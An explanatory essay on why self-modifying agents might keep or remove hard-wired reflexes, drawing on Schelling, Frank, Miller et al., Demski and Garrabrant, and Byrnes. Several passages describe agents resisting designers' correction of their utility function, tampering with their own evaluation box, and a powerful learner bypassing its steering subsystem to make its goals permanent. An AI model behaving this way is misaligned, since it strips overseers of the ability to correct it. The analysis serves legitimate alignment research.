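The theorem doesn't guarantee that a realistic agent keeps its reflexes. It applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a robot that always stays away from stairs could delete its cliff reflex without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and that modifications affect its beliefs and utilities only through what the agent does.

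A more serious limitation for this question is that the theorem assumes the agent's original policy is already optimal. Such an agent finds the best action at every step, and in the model this takes no time, so the agent has no use for a reflex that acts before its planner has finished. The theorem can therefore show that an ideal agent's goals are stable, but not whether an agent with a slow and fallible planner would keep its reflexes. The hourly calculation is a better guide to that, though it shows only what the agent should do, which doesn't prove that the agent would do it.

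Realistic agents could also remove mechanisms that their designers want them to keep. Everitt and colleagues give the example of exploration, in which an agent sometimes tries an action other than the one it thinks best. Exploration protects the agent from getting stuck with a false picture of the world. But it usually lowers expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a misspecified utility function. Such an agent could also remove a cliff reflex if it falsely believed that its planner never misjudges a drop.

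### Responses that work because nobody can stop them

In the cases so far, being able to suppress a reflex helps an agent that uses the ability well. The economist Thomas Schelling described situations in which an agent is better off without that kind of ability. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that bargainers can gain power over others by binding themselves. A kidnapper who wants to free his victim may fear that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, to give himself a reason to stay silent.

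The economist Robert Frank extended this idea to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith wants to steal. Jones could recover it by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones acts only on such calculations, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he knows that theft makes Jones too angry to consider the lost earnings, he will probably leave it alone.

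Suppose Jones's reputation for anger reduces the chance of theft from 10% to 1%. His expected loss falls from $20 to $3, even though he loses more when a theft occurs. But if thieves can't tell that he is prone to anger, the chance stays at 10%, and his anger raises his expected loss to $30. His anger reduces his expected loss only if other people can recognise it and believe he won't overrule it.

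Frank argued that emotions can show a person's character because they produce signs that are difficult to fake, such as a blush. Other people know that a person cannot control her blushing, so it can help convince them that she is honest. She would lose this advantage of a hard-wired response if she could blush or stop blushing at will.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply this reasoning to an AI that can rewrite its goals. (The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.) In their example, the AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well, but it would gain nothing by paying after she had done so. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so both may end up worse off than if the AI could bind itself. The AI could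 fix this by visibly changing its utility function so that it would hate to break its word.

Omohundro had already accepted a similar exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and reveal that desire to deter attackers. Bostrom also allows that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal. In both cases the agent changes its goals because the change serves its original goals, which is consistent with its usual reason for protecting them.

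Miller and his colleagues say most changes of this kind require three conditions. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would therefore have little reason to change, but one among many close rivals might give up nearly all its original goals to survive. The argument uses game theory and invented cases, and it doesn't show how often real agents would meet the conditions.

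An agent that can rewrite all its reflexes has trouble binding itself. Suppose it installs a reflex to retaliate against thieves but keeps its goals the same. After a theft, retaliating would only cost it money, so it would want to delete the reflex, and a thief who knew it could do so would expect this. To make the threat credible, the agent must also give up its access to the reflex. Alternatively, it could change its utility function so that it wants revenge. It then wouldn't want to undo the change after a theft, because it would judge the change by its new goal.

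Even a credible commitment can be a mistake. Somebody may pick up Jones's briefcase by accident, and Jones, angry and unable to reconsider, will spend $300 taking an innocent person to court. He would do better if he could make an exception for accidents, but then thieves would have a reason to pretend they took the briefcase by accident.

### Parts that work against each other

An idealised agent may not judge all its parts from a single point of view. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant survey the problems of an agent that is part of the world it acts on and is made of parts that can be changed. They call the problem of keeping these parts from working against each other "subsystem alignment", and an agent may face adversaries within itself as well as outside.

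Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a deliberately simple design. One subsystem aims only to have accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to measure how well it is achieving its goals in the world. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, its easiest way to score well may be to make the first believe that things are going well. They admit that real subsystems are seldom separate agents with their own goals, but they still recommend designs that don't depend on the parts being about equally powerful, a property they call robustness to relative scale.

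Reflexes are an obvious place to look for this kind of failure, because a hard-wired reflex stays as simple as it was when evolution or an engineer produced it, while the planner may keep learning. A design that is safe with a weak planner could therefore become unsafe as the planner improves, even if the reflex doesn't change.

Demski and Garrabrant also explain why anyone would build an agent out of parts with different aims. Splitting a large task into smaller ones may be the only efficient way to do it, but a part that handles a small task can pursue it in ways that don't serve the large one. If an agent that builds houses creates a helper to build stairs, the helper should care about stairs as parts of houses, without having to contain a whole house-building agent. A cliff reflex is connected to the robot's wider goals only through whoever sets its threshold.

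Byrnes discussed this problem with a reader in 2020, using an earlier version of his model in which simple, hard-wired parts of the brain steer a powerful learner, the neocortex. The reader worried that a much stronger neocortex could trick or bypass the steering parts, either to get more reward or to keep its goals from being changed again. Byrnes agreed, and expected that if someone built an AI this way without great care, the learner would eventually become clever enough to undermine the steering parts, making the goals it had at that point permanent.

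Byrnes hoped that the steering part of an AI could be more complex than its counterpart in the brain, because it could use less powerful AI systems running faster, in many copies, with tools for inspecting the learner. He also hoped designers could give the learner a motive from the start not to undermine the steering part. He wasn't confident that either approach would work, and he worried that such a motive might not survive as the learner came to understand the world in new terms.

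This is compatible with his later claim that the clever part of the brain can't outwit the simple part, which has no aims. An AI's designers do have aims, and they want the steering signals to keep correcting the learner. A plan to stop those corrections could thwart the designers even if the steering part had rated it highly, as it might rate a person's plan to change her own drives.

When Byrnes tries a new food and loves it, a signal from the simpler part of his brain gives him a new goal, and he is delighted. But he would be reluctant to read nihilistic philosophers if he thought doing so might make him stop caring about the future. So a person may welcome some changes to her goals and resist others. The simple argument for goal preservation doesn't predict this unless openness to certain changes is one of her goals.

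Neither Byrnes nor Demski and Garrabrant prove that a capable planner would undermine its reflexes. They assume that the planner can represent the simpler part, can influence it, and expects to gain if that part fails. A robot whose only aim is to deliver parcels intact may gain nothing by disabling a sensor that prevents falls.

### A limit that the agent endorses

A hard-wired prohibition rules out particular acts, so an agent that plans toward outcomes may reach a forbidden outcome through an act the prohibition doesn't cover. But if the agent endorses the prohibition because it also wants to avoid that outcome, it has no reason to look for such an act. A robot that wants to avoid falling won't look for a way to go down the stairwell without triggering its cliff sensor.

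*Embedded Agency* describes two agents whose incentives to tamper with a limit differ because the limit is connected to their goals in different ways. Both contain a box that evaluates what happens. The first agent's goal is to get a high score from the box, so once it understands its situation, it has a reason to tamper with the box. The second agent uses the box to score the predicted outcome of each plan before acting. The box scores plans to tamper with it by the same standard as any other plan, and those plans get a low score. Demski and Garrabrant report that this change removes the incentive to tamper, although designers still have to specify which outcomes the box should score highly.

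Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with a quantilizer, a proposed agent that avoids extreme plans. It starts with a range of plans that its designers generally trust and picks at random from, say, the best 1%, instead of always taking the very best. This limits the harm from a plan that looks much better than it is. But the limit is built into how the agent chooses and isn't part of its goal. They conclude that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the limit when it improves itself or builds another agent. Similarly, an agent has no special reason to preserve a reflex that it has never had a reason to endorse.

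The hourly calculation can supply such a reason. If the robot suspects that its planner would suppress more than 20% of the true alarms along with 80% of the false ones, it should prefer a cliff reflex that the planner can't suppress. It can reach this conclusion through its own reasoning, so it accepts the limit in pursuit of its own goals. But if it later comes to trust its planner, rightly or wrongly, it will want to be able to suppress the reflex again. A planner that misjudges floors may also misjudge its own reliability, so Simplex puts the safeguard beyond the planner's control and doesn't rely on its agreement.
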